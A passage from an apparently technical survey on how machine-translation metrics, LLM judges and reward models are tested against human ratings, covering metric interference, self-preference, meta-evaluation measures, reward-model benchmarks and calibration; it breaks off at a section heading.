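Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores usually score 85 on COMET. If a translation chosen with the help of COMET has the same combination but scores 88, MintAdjust replaces the 88 with 85. It removes the three extra points whether they are an error or a real improvement that only COMET detected. MintAdjust also can't remove an error that all the other metrics share, because their scores will be too high as well.

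The team tested MintAdjust on the WMT24 entry, using greedy translations from Tower-v2 as training data and a random forest (an average over many decision trees) as the predictor. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric matches human raters in how it ranks pairs of systems and how confident it is in each ranking. Every pair includes the Tower-v2 entry, and the last column covers only the pairs that compare it with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

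| Score | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, which chose the translations | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust's advantage over uncorrected COMET is 0.0001 on all pairs, which is no improvement in practice, and 0.0071 on strong systems. The strong-system figure is based on 32 comparisons (three opponents in each of 11 language pairs, minus one missing system), so the total gain there is equivalent to less than a quarter of one comparison.

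Although COMET was used to choose the translations, it still ranked this entry slightly more accurately than any of the four baseline metrics that developers might have used instead. Replacing COMET with any one of these alone would not have helped here, and replacing it with chrF would have made the ranking much worse.

Pombal and colleagues also tried MintAdjust with other inputs. It reached 0.8656 on all pairs when it used only metrics that compare with a reference and was trained on all the competing systems that had not used COMET. That is a sizable improvement, but they found this combination by trying several on the same test data, so it may do less well on new data. A plain average of the same metrics' scores for individual translations reached 0.8457, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. With word-matching metrics alone, MintAdjust reached at most 0.6505.

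The method also requires knowing which metric interfered. This was known for Tower-v2, but a commercial developer may not disclose it, and a system may have used several metrics at different stages.

### LLM judges as rewards and as evaluators

LLM judges behave much like learned metrics when developers use them to select outputs. Pombal and colleagues used two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR decoding in Chinese-to-English translation. Decoding with Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 and InstructScore's slightly, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Decoding with InstructScore also raised both judges' scores and lowered both metrics. A developer who used one judge for selection and the other for evaluation would have seen a small improvement in either case.

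Judges can also be biased towards a system that nobody optimized against them. Pombal and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Panickssery and colleagues and by Verga and colleagues, in which LLM judges tended to favor outputs from their own model family, a bias called *self-preference*. Verga and colleagues recommend using several judges from different families. Unlike interference, self-preference needs no training or selection, but the two can combine if a developer trains a policy on one model's verdicts and then evaluates it with a newer model from the same family.

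The 2025 WMT competition allows a small check on self-preference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges and also ranked translations by both models. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge placed GPT-4.1's translations second, and the Command A judge placed them fourth. But the Command A judge placed Command A's own translations eighth, while the GPT-4.1 judge placed them joint third. For Czech, the GPT-4.1 judge placed GPT-4.1 second, and the Command A judge placed it first. These two tables give no sign of consistent self-preference, but they can't rule it out because they contain no human ratings to compare the rankings with.

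The organizers had included the judges partly to reduce bias towards systems that choose their outputs with trained metrics, but then learned that some participants had used the same judging method, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward model. They warned that combining several learned metrics may not remove the problem, because their scores often correlate highly.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first by automatic scores on all but one language pair. Human raters later placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall in the human evaluation, winning 14 language pairs.

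The scores for Egyptian Arabic show how this could happen. The ranking gave equal weight to three trained metrics and two judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT was first or joint first on all three metrics but seventh with both judges, and had the highest average. Gemini was first with the GPT-4.1 judge and second with the other, but eighth overall. CometKiwi gave Gemini's translations a score of 0.552, lower than the 0.596 it gave those of Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model.

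One would expect this pattern from a system optimized against trained metrics. The scores alone do not prove that the system was optimized this way, because metrics can also be inaccurate for a system that never used them, especially in a dialect for which they had little training data. But the result shows that a ranking can be wrong even when it combines five scores from three kinds of scorer.

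Selecting outputs with scorers remained common in 2026. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system in which candidates compete in a round-robin vote. The paper reports much higher correlation with human judgments than more standard methods of decoding with quality scores, so this claim does not rely on another metric.

### A peer-review system scored on its own rewards

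A clear case from reinforcement learning is the training of a language model to review scientific papers. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rewarded it for five things:

- including the required sections and keeping to a length limit
- searching the literature a moderate number of times
- matching the citations in the text to the reference list
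- citing only papers that its searches had found
- resembling a human-written review of the same paper, as scored by a reward model called POLAR

They then used all five as evaluation metrics on papers held out from training. They added a separate similarity model, Qwen3-Reranker, and asked people to choose between each system's review and one written by a human reviewer.

| Measure | InternReviewer | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 before training |
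|---|---|---|---|
| Format (reward) | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| Searches (reward) | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.76 |
| Citation format (reward) | 0.79 | −0.45 | −0.93 |
| Citations found by search (reward) | 0.86 | −0.46 | −0.82 |
| POLAR (reward) | −0.91 | −2.05 | −2.36 |
| Reranker (not a reward) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Share of human choices won | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

InternReviewer leads on all five rewards but not on either of the other two measures. Su and colleagues write in their conclusion that their models surpass GPT-5 and Gemini in human preference, but for reviews, GPT-5.2 is ahead in their own results.

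The lead over GPT-5.2 on the rewards is still partly informative. The citation check compares each reference with a log of what the model retrieved, so a higher score means fewer invented references, which is valuable regardless of who measures it. The search reward is harder to defend as a measure of quality because it penalizes any system that searches more often than the target range, and more searching does not necessarily make a review worse. Su and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score on this reward to excessive searching.

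Training also improved results on the measures that were not part of the reward. The reranker's score rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and the share of human choices rose from 0.80 to 0.85. All the shares are multiples of 0.05, as would be expected if each system had only 20 comparisons. If so, InternReviewer's result would differ by only one comparison from those of GPT-5.2 and the original Qwen3 model.

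The separate scorer was not reliable either. Su and colleagues trained a second model, InternAdvocate, to write authors' replies to reviews. The reranker again ranked GPT-5.2 first, 0.93 to 0.91, but people chose InternAdvocate's replies over human ones 80 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's only 55 percent. Su and colleagues take the strong correlation between POLAR and the reranker as support for both, but both measure similarity to a human-written text, so they could agree and still miss something readers care about.

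### Whether separate scorers are independent enough

Gehrmann gives two reasons why the two fields should keep separate scorers even if they share methods. The first is Goodhart's law. A scorer may predict preferences well on common outputs but fail on rare ones, and optimization pushes systems toward the rare ones. The second is the risk of a monoculture, in which everyone optimizes for the same few benchmarks and developers improve their scores without making better systems.

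Using different scorers for training and evaluation helps. Evaluating with the training score counts all of its errors as progress, while evaluating with a separate scorer counts only the errors the two share. In the example with correlated errors, the measured gain was 1.5 times the true gain with the second scorer and would have been twice the true gain with the first. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, evaluating with PaLM 2 likewise revealed more over-optimization than evaluating with a judge trained on the reward models' preference data.

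But scorers from different companies can still make many of the same errors. Gehrmann had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 judge whether summaries followed from their source articles. The two agreed in 89 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human raters. The LLM judges he tested matched the human labels about 70 to 74 percent of the time. If two judges were each right 72 percent of the time and erred independently, they would agree in only 60 percent of cases. To agree in 89 percent, they must both contradict the human label in about 22 percent of cases, which means that when one judge contradicts it, the other also does about four times in five.

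Some of those shared contradictions probably come from mistakes in the labels, since human raters often disagreed with each other, so the judges' true errors may overlap less than this calculation suggests. Still, the figures give little support for treating one of these models as an independent check on a policy trained with the other.

Gehrmann's two recommendations are also in tension. Even if each field keeps its own scorers, those scorers will tend to share more errors if both fields adopt the same methods, preference data and pretrained models. Sharing procedures, such as how to test a scorer or handle ties, carries much less of this risk than sharing data. Where possible, an evaluation scorer should therefore use ratings from different people and a different pretrained model from the training scorer. Developers would also have to avoid using the evaluation scorer to choose among training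 runs, because that would make it part of the optimization.

Developers can test whether an evaluation scorer is independent of the training scorer by comparing its scores with human ratings on systems that did not use the training scorer, then checking whether the optimized system fits the same relation. Pombal and colleagues ran this test for COMET on English-to-Chinese translations from WMT24. The system that had used COMET for decoding scored higher on COMET than its human ratings would predict, based on the relation in the other systems. The same test would work for a reward model and a judge, using human ratings of sampled outputs from the policy and from several systems trained without that reward model.

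## How reward models and metrics are themselves tested

Comparing a scorer with human ratings is also the standard way to test it before use. Researchers measure agreement between the two in many ways, and a scorer can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Individual outputs and whole systems

Suppose N translation systems each translate the same M sentences. Let z(i, j) be the human score for system i's translation of sentence j, and x(i, j) the metric's score. *Segment-level* agreement compares x with z for individual translations. *System-level* agreement first averages each system's scores over all the sentences,

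X(i) = (1/M) × Σⱼ x(i, j) and Z(i) = (1/M) × Σⱼ z(i, j),

and then compares X with Z.

The simplest comparison is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that the metric orders as people do. At the system level,

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which X(a) − X(b) and Z(a) − Z(b) have the same sign) / (N(N − 1)/2).

The segment-level version does the same with two translations of one sentence.

A scorer can be accurate on individual sentences but wrong about which system is better, or the reverse. Suppose people rate system A's translation 3 points above system B's on 60 percent of sentences and 2 points below it on the other 40 percent, so A is better by 1 point on average. One scorer makes random errors that are equally likely to raise or lower each gap by 10 points. It ranks the two translations correctly on only about half the sentences, but over a large test set its errors average out and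 it ranks A first. Another scorer makes no random errors but gives B a constant bonus of 2.5 points for its style. It ranks the two translations correctly on every sentence, but it scores B higher by 1.5 points on average.

| Scorer | Sentences ordered correctly | A's average lead over 1,000 sentences | System ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors of 10 points | about 50% | 1.0, give or take 0.3 | A, almost always |
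| Bonus of 2.5 points for B | 100% | −1.5 | B |

The random errors are much larger than the real gap on any one sentence, but they mostly cancel in the average, where the typical error is 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. The bonus lowers the gaps from 3 and −2 to 0.5 and −4.5. The ranking on every sentence is still correct, but the average gap has the wrong sign, and adding more sentences will not correct it.

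Segment-level agreement also depends on how researchers group the scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 measures, which combine four groupings with three correlation coefficients. For example, global grouping pools all the scores into one correlation, while input-level grouping calculates a correlation across the systems for each input, then averages the results. On a data set of news summaries, no two of the 12 measures ranked the metrics in the same order.

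The team preferred global grouping with Pearson's correlation because it distinguished best between metrics and ranked them most consistently across random halves of the data. But global grouping also rewards the wrong thing, even though it is consistent.

### Ties and near-ties

Because human ratings contain many ties, the segment-level measure *acc_eq* gives metrics credit for matching them:

acc_eq = (C + T) / number of pairs,

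where C counts the pairs that the metric and people order the same way, and T the pairs that both treat as ties. Metrics rarely produce exact ties, so researchers choose a threshold below which a gap counts as one, and they pick the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

Suppose three translations of a sentence have penalties of 0, 0 and 5, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.89 and 0.60. Without a threshold for ties, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. With a threshold of 0.05, it gets all three right. A threshold of 0.4 would make every pair a tie, and only one would be right.

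Near-ties between whole systems cause a similar problem, because chance can decide which of two almost equal systems comes out ahead. *Soft pairwise accuracy* therefore compares degrees of confidence:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over system pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|).

Here p_human is the p-value of a one-sided test of whether system a is better than system b, based on the human scores, and p_metric is the same for the metric's scores. If the two values are 0.45 and 0.55, the human and metric scores favour different systems, but only weakly. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as a complete error, while the soft version gives 0.90. If the values are 0.01 and 0.99, the scores strongly favour different systems, and the soft version gives only 0.02.

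### Outlier systems that inflate correlations

For years, WMT measured system-level agreement with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if human and metric scores lie exactly on a rising line. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one or two very bad systems can produce a high r by themselves. If humans and a metric both score a broken system far below the others, a line will fit the points well even when the metric orders the remaining systems almost at random.

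They looked for outliers in the human scores alone, so as not to discard systems that the metric had misjudged. For each system with score s, they calculated

(s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median),

and removed the system if the result was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The median changes little when one system is extremely bad, whereas the mean and standard deviation can shift a lot. The table shows r for two language pairs from WMT 2019. ESIM is a metric fitted to human ratings, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with its source instead of a reference.

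| Metric | English–German, all 22 systems | Without 2 outliers | Gujarati–English, all 11 systems | Without 1 outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

When outliers were removed for English to German, YiSi-2 went from apparently excellent to useless, and BLEU, which had looked nearly as good as ESIM, no longer did. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised the correlations, because most metrics had scored it too high. Leaving it out hides that mistake, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

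They also tested an earlier WMT finding that metrics became unreliable among the best systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Correlations over so few systems are too unstable to support the earlier conclusion. Pairwise accuracy reduces the influence of outliers but does not remove it. With 22 systems and two outliers, 41 of the 231 pairs include an outlier, and most of these are easy to rank.

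The same effect can distort attempts to test metrics without human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models damage reference texts to six degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. A good metric's scores should fall as the damage increases. To check the method, they compared the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking based on human judgments.

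The two rankings of metrics had correlations above 0.9 for some questions and answers in Czech and Slovak, but only 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. The correlation reached 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, partly because ROUGE's default settings discard Cyrillic letters. This made the ROUGE variants fail completely, and these outliers among the metrics, rather than among the translation systems, made the overall ranking easy to reproduce.

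### Metrics that see only part of the input

*Sentinel metrics* test the meta-evaluation measures used to rank metrics. Each sentinel is given too little information to judge a translation properly, so a sound meta-evaluation measure should rank it low. The 2024 WMT metrics task included one that used only the source, one that used only the reference and one that used only the translation.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared how four segment-level measures ranked 26 metrics for English-to-German translation, including these three. The table gives the ranks, with the 2022 version of COMET for comparison. The paper proposed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP).

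| Metric | Input-level Pearson | Global Pearson | acc_eq | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the translation | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sees only the source | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |
| Sees only the reference | 25 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| COMET | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |

Global Pearson ranked the source-only sentinel 13th, three places above CometKiwi, although the sentinel uses only the source sentence and so gives every translation of it the same score. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric that predicts difficulty from the source will correlate with human scores across sentences, even though it doesn't distinguish good translations from bad ones.

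The acc_eq measure ranked the translation-only sentinel sixth, ahead of COMET. It also gives a score of 0.429 on these data to a metric that treats every pair as a tie, because that metric is correct whenever people gave a tie. BLEU scored only slightly higher, at 0.431, and the best metric scored 0.542.

PDP takes the score differences between translations of the same sentence, pools them across all sentences, and calculates one Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences. It therefore never compares translations of different sentences, but it does account for the size of each difference. The team built artificial metrics that each reported one kind of MQM error perfectly. PDP's ranking of these metrics correlated more strongly with the average severity of the errors than acc_eq's did (0.74 versus 0.30), while acc_eq's ranking correlated more strongly with the number of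 errors.

PDP ranks the translation-only sentinel lower, but this is not conclusive evidence for PDP, because fluency errors are real errors and nobody knows which rank the sentinel deserves. Additional human ratings provide more convincing evidence. WMT had two further rounds of human annotation for English to German in 2023. When the researchers treated these rounds as metrics, PDP ranked them first and second, while acc_eq ranked them fifth and eighth, below several automatic metrics.

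PDP also has weaknesses. It is more sensitive than acc_eq to a single extreme score, and less sensitive to a metric unfairly favoring one system. Dilanni and Deutsch consider the lower sensitivity to favoritism an advantage, because system-level measures exist to detect it. But anyone who relies on PDP alone could miss the kind of constant bonus that reversed the ranking in the example.

### Benchmarks for reward models

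Researchers test reward models mainly by accuracy. The original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the preferred one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts three wrong answers instead of one, so a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four and would get 25 percent by guessing. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

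Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the format, which requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that orders 90 percent of pairs correctly would do this only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent. Like the original, RewardBench 2 relies on LLM judges for some labels. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

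*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* presents a two-part benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The first part contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Besides accuracy on single votes, PPE measures how well a reward model reproduces the users' ranking of 20 language models, which is a true system-level test.

The second part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which programs have marked as correct or incorrect. PPE runs best-of-n on them and records how often the chosen response is correct as n rises to 32. If accuracy starts to fall as n rises, the reward model is being over-optimized, which happened to many models on programming problems. The test is mild, because choosing from 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5. PPE describes this as similar to reinforcement learning, but Gao,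 Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

In PPE, a baseline based on length serves much the same purpose as a sentinel. It averaged 46 percent on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and 31 percent on programming. The best reward model averaged 69 percent. Two other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, scored below 50 percent on programming, which is worse than guessing.

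### From benchmark score to trained policy

To find out which reward models produce the best policies, the PPE researchers trained language models with different reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the results. They report that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. According to Gehrmann, the experiment also showed that pessimistic scores, which emphasize a reward model's weakest results, predicted the outcome better than averages did. The researchers trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lai and colleagues point out uses a fixed set of responses. The policies therefore had less opportunity to find new outputs that a reward model overrates.

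*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies, and the way researchers measured accuracy considerably affected how well it predicted policy quality.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted results well for best-of-n sampling but were useful but less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a policy could become much worse if it and the reward model came from different base models. Because the best reward model depends on the policy, a developer who takes the top model on the leaderboard may choose badly.

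Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of benchmark best predict over-optimization. They recommend that a benchmark compare many right and many wrong responses from a variety of models, and that the right and wrong responses differ as little as possible except in correctness. But the designs that best tracked over-optimization were worse at predicting some other results of training. This is plausible, because a reward that is the same for every output can't be exploited but can't improve a policy either. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using over-optimization as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the final goal.

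### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found that two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, produced opposite results when used for training. Both models write an explanation before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B chose correctly in 74.1 percent of pairs from HelpSteer3 and RRM-32B in 74.7 percent, and their scores were equally close on RewardBench 2 and PPE. When the team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model, the reward rose in both cases. However, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

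RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed much more in their explanations than in their choices. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference explanation in 59.0 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. The team therefore proposes a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs for which both the choice and the reasons are right. Qwen3-14B chose correctly on 74.1 percent of pairs, so its fidelity score is 74.1 × (1 − 0.400), or 44.5 percent. RRM-32B's score is 30.6 percent.

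Across seven reward models, the fidelity score correlated far more strongly than accuracy with the trained policy's average benchmark result. But RRM-32B is an outlier of the kind Mathur and colleagues warned about, so the table also gives the correlations for the other six models, recalculated from the scores in the paper.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
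|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy when RRM-32B is excluded, but most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from this one model. The remaining six are all versions of Qwen3, too few and too similar to establish how large the advantage is. However, developers need to detect reward models that ruin a policy, and accuracy did not identify this one. The fidelity score also depends on Gemini-3-Pro's explanations and judgments.

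### Social bias behind a high rank

A high rank does not guarantee low social bias either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their results on tests of safety, ethics and bias. Models with higher scores tended to be better at recognizing safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

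Models that scored higher on RewardBench were more likely to choose sentences that contradict stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be due to chance). In a separate test that changed only the pronoun in a sentence, RewardBench scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the gender bias (−0.09). The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared only models built on the same family of base models, so a newer or better base model could explain them.

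Averages can hide biases that point in opposite directions. One Skywork reward model looked almost neutral on average across all types of stereotype, but it preferred the stereotypical sentence in 64 percent of pairs about gender and only 43 percent of pairs about race. Measured bias also depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced this model's preference for male pronouns by more than half, so a single bias score describes a reward model only under the conditions tested.

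### Which level RewardBench tests

Gehrmann argues that benchmarks like RewardBench 2 are closer to system-level assessments because they report overall accuracy at finding the highest-rated output. He suggests that neglecting the segment level may help explain why these benchmarks predict training results poorly.

His description does not match how the benchmark works. Each item compares responses to one prompt, and the benchmark marks the reward model right or wrong on that item before averaging. It does not average the scores of each language model's responses or rank the language models. Random errors therefore count against the reward model item by item instead of cancelling out. Picking the best of four responses provides less information than ranking all four, but it is still a segment-level task.

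The remedy could be the opposite of the one Gehrmann proposes. In the earlier example, the scorer with a constant bonus for B orders every pair correctly, so it would score 100% on a benchmark of such pairs. Best-of-n with one translation from each system would also choose the better translation every time. But if a policy could only change its style for all sentences at once, switching from A's style to B's would raise its average score by 1.5 points and lower its true quality by 1 point. Reinforcement learning partly compares whole policies, so a system-level test such as PPE's ranking of 20 language models can reveal faults that don't show up in item-by-item accuracy.

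### What accuracy misses about the size of scores

Gehrmann's stronger point is that accuracy does not measure calibration. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model is *calibrated* if people choose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(g) when the scores differ by g. If the scores differ by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, on any topic.

Suppose three reward models each order 80 percent of pairs correctly, and each gives every pair the same score gap. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if people made the predicted choice and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The last column shows how many times as likely the optimal policy is to produce the higher-scoring response as the lower-scoring one, if both were equally likely before training and β is 1.

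| Gap | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Brier score | Ratio after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 80% | 0.236 | 1.1 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 4 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 80% | 0.196 | 99 |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank these models equal, although they would train very different policies.

Existing benchmarks partly test calibration. PPE calculates a Brier score for the ranking of language models, but not for single responses. In the ties domain of RewardBench 2, where prompts have several correct answers, a reward model gets full credit only if every correct answer scores above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the correct answers score between 4.0 and 4.3 and the best wrong answer scores 2.0, the model passes. If the correct answers range from 4 to 8 and the best wrong answer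 scores 3, the order is right but the gap is too small. The domain has only 102 prompts but makes up a sixth of the final score. The Skywork model that led the paper's leaderboard scored 81.2 in this domain, while two lower-ranked models scored about 90. The domain tests relative gaps, not whether a response that scores 1 point higher is chosen 73 percent of the time, so Gehrmann is right that existing benchmarks don't measure full calibration.

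Calibration matters more for some uses than for others. Best-of-n needs only the order of the responses to one prompt. Standard DPO, which Gehrmann mentions as a method that trains on score differences, computes those scores from the policy's own probabilities. If a separate reward model labels the pairs, DPO uses only which response that model prefers, so the size of the model's score gaps has no effect.

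In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the score gaps matters. Doubling β corrects scores that are all twice too large, but no single β can correct a scale that varies between topics. If equally strong preferences produce gaps of 4 for code and 1 for letters, then training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 55 for code and by 2.7 for letters, so the policy changes much more on code for no good reason.

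Gaps can also be too small to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues among work showing that the distribution of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. The reason lies in how the policy learns. Apart from the KL penalty, its update is the average of

(r − average r) × gradient of ln π(y|x).

If a reward model orders all responses correctly but scores them 100 times closer together, the updates are also 100 times smaller. Some algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which restores the size of the updates but also magnifies meaningless gaps between equally good answers. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, because a reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical outputs and give another's nearly equal scores.

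Raw score gaps from different reward models are not comparable. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez swapped male and female pronouns, the average score change per occupation was 27 points for one reward model and 0.002 for another. Most of this difference comes from the two models' scales, so the researchers compared models by how often each one preferred the male or the female version.

Developers could test calibration with human-labeled pairs they often already have. They would group the pairs by score gap and compare how often people chose the higher-scoring response with how often the model predicts they would. If the model is calibrated, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time when the gap is about 1. With 400 such pairs, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points. Repeating the test for code, letters and medical questions would show whether a gap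 means the same thing in each.

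## Cross-tests between the fields and methods built for both

Researchers can compare a metric and a reward model directly by testing both against human ratings of the same outputs. Gehrmann did this twice in 2025, first running a translation metric on part of a reward-model benchmark, then running prompted language models on part of a metrics benchmark. He concludes that reward-modeling approaches perform worse than dedicated metrics on these specialized tasks, but in both cases the results support a weaker conclusion.

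### A translation metric on a reward-model benchmark

The first test uses *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which translates RewardBench into 23 languages. It also adds a task in which a scorer reads a source text and two translations and has to pick the translation that people rated higher.

MAPLE, a data set from *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (Zhu, Trenous and colleagues, 2024), has five translations of each source sentence: one human reference and four outputs of a single 7-billion-parameter system. Two professional translators scored each translation from 1 to 6. To make hard pairs, Gureja and colleagues set aside the best and worst translations and drew two of the remaining three, with ratings close together but at least 0.5 points apart. Each of the four translation directions has 100 hard pairs.

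Scorers did consistently worse on these pairs than on easy ones, and Gureja and colleagues saw a need for more sophisticated methods. But they had not tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi. This quality-estimation metric has 550 million parameters and learns to rate whole sentences and single words at the same time (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022).

The table gives the percentage of hard pairs ordered correctly. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi only with GPT-4o and Aya Expanse. The other two rows come from Gureja and colleagues.

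| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| Eurus reward model, 7 billion | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 56 | 61 | 67.5 | 85 | 67.4 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |

For English to Chinese, CometKiwi leads GPT-4o by six points, but Llama 3.1 and the much smaller Gemma 2 both reach 85. CometKiwi therefore leads the best language model in this direction by at most one pair.

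Even CometKiwi's six-point lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. Both scorers judged the same 100 pairs, so the comparison depends only on the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. If CometKiwi was right on every pair that GPT-4o got right and on six more, the difference is statistically significant (sign test, p = 0.03). If CometKiwi alone was right on seven pairs and GPT-4o alone on one, p rises to 0.07, and it rises further if they disagreed on more pairs. GPT-4o's 18-point lead for Chinese to English is significant however the two scorers' errors overlap.

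The clearest difference is in translations into English, where the metric, CometKiwi, averages 59.0 and GPT-4o averages 74.0. For translations out of English, CometKiwi averages 77.0 and GPT-4o 70.5. Over all 400 pairs, GPT-4o leads by about four points, with a standard error of about three if the two scorers' errors are independent.

Eurus is the most relevant comparison for deciding whether the fields should learn from each other, because it is a trained reward model, while GPT-4o, Aya Expanse and Llama 3.1 are LLM judges. CometKiwi has less than a tenth of Eurus's parameters and comes within a point of its average, though the two models have different strengths. This supports Gehrmann's advice to include a dedicated metric as a baseline whenever a reward-model benchmark contains a task that metrics already cover. A stronger baseline than Gehrmann's was also available. *Scaling up COMETKIWI*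 (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a version whose rank correlation with human judgments was up to 10 points higher (on a scale where 100 is perfect) than that of the 2022 model.

The hard pairs mostly compare outputs of one small system, so they are weak evidence of how well these scorers separate strong systems. Some labels may also be wrong, because the translators used a slider with steps of 0.2 and the smallest allowed gap is only two and a half steps.

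A larger test would need no new annotation, because MAPLE has about 1,100 source sentences per direction. Detecting a true difference of six points four times out of five would take roughly 350 to 600 pairs per direction, depending on how much the scorers' errors overlap.

Translation quality affects the rest of this benchmark as well. When Gureja and colleagues replaced an older translation model with Google Translate, reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the translated prompts. LLM judges scored an average of 3 percent lower than in English, and other kinds of reward model scored more than 8 percent lower. Translation errors may therefore explain part of these drops. People checked the translations and removed prompts with several errors, and a quality-estimation metric could help with this task.

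### Prompted judges on a metrics benchmark

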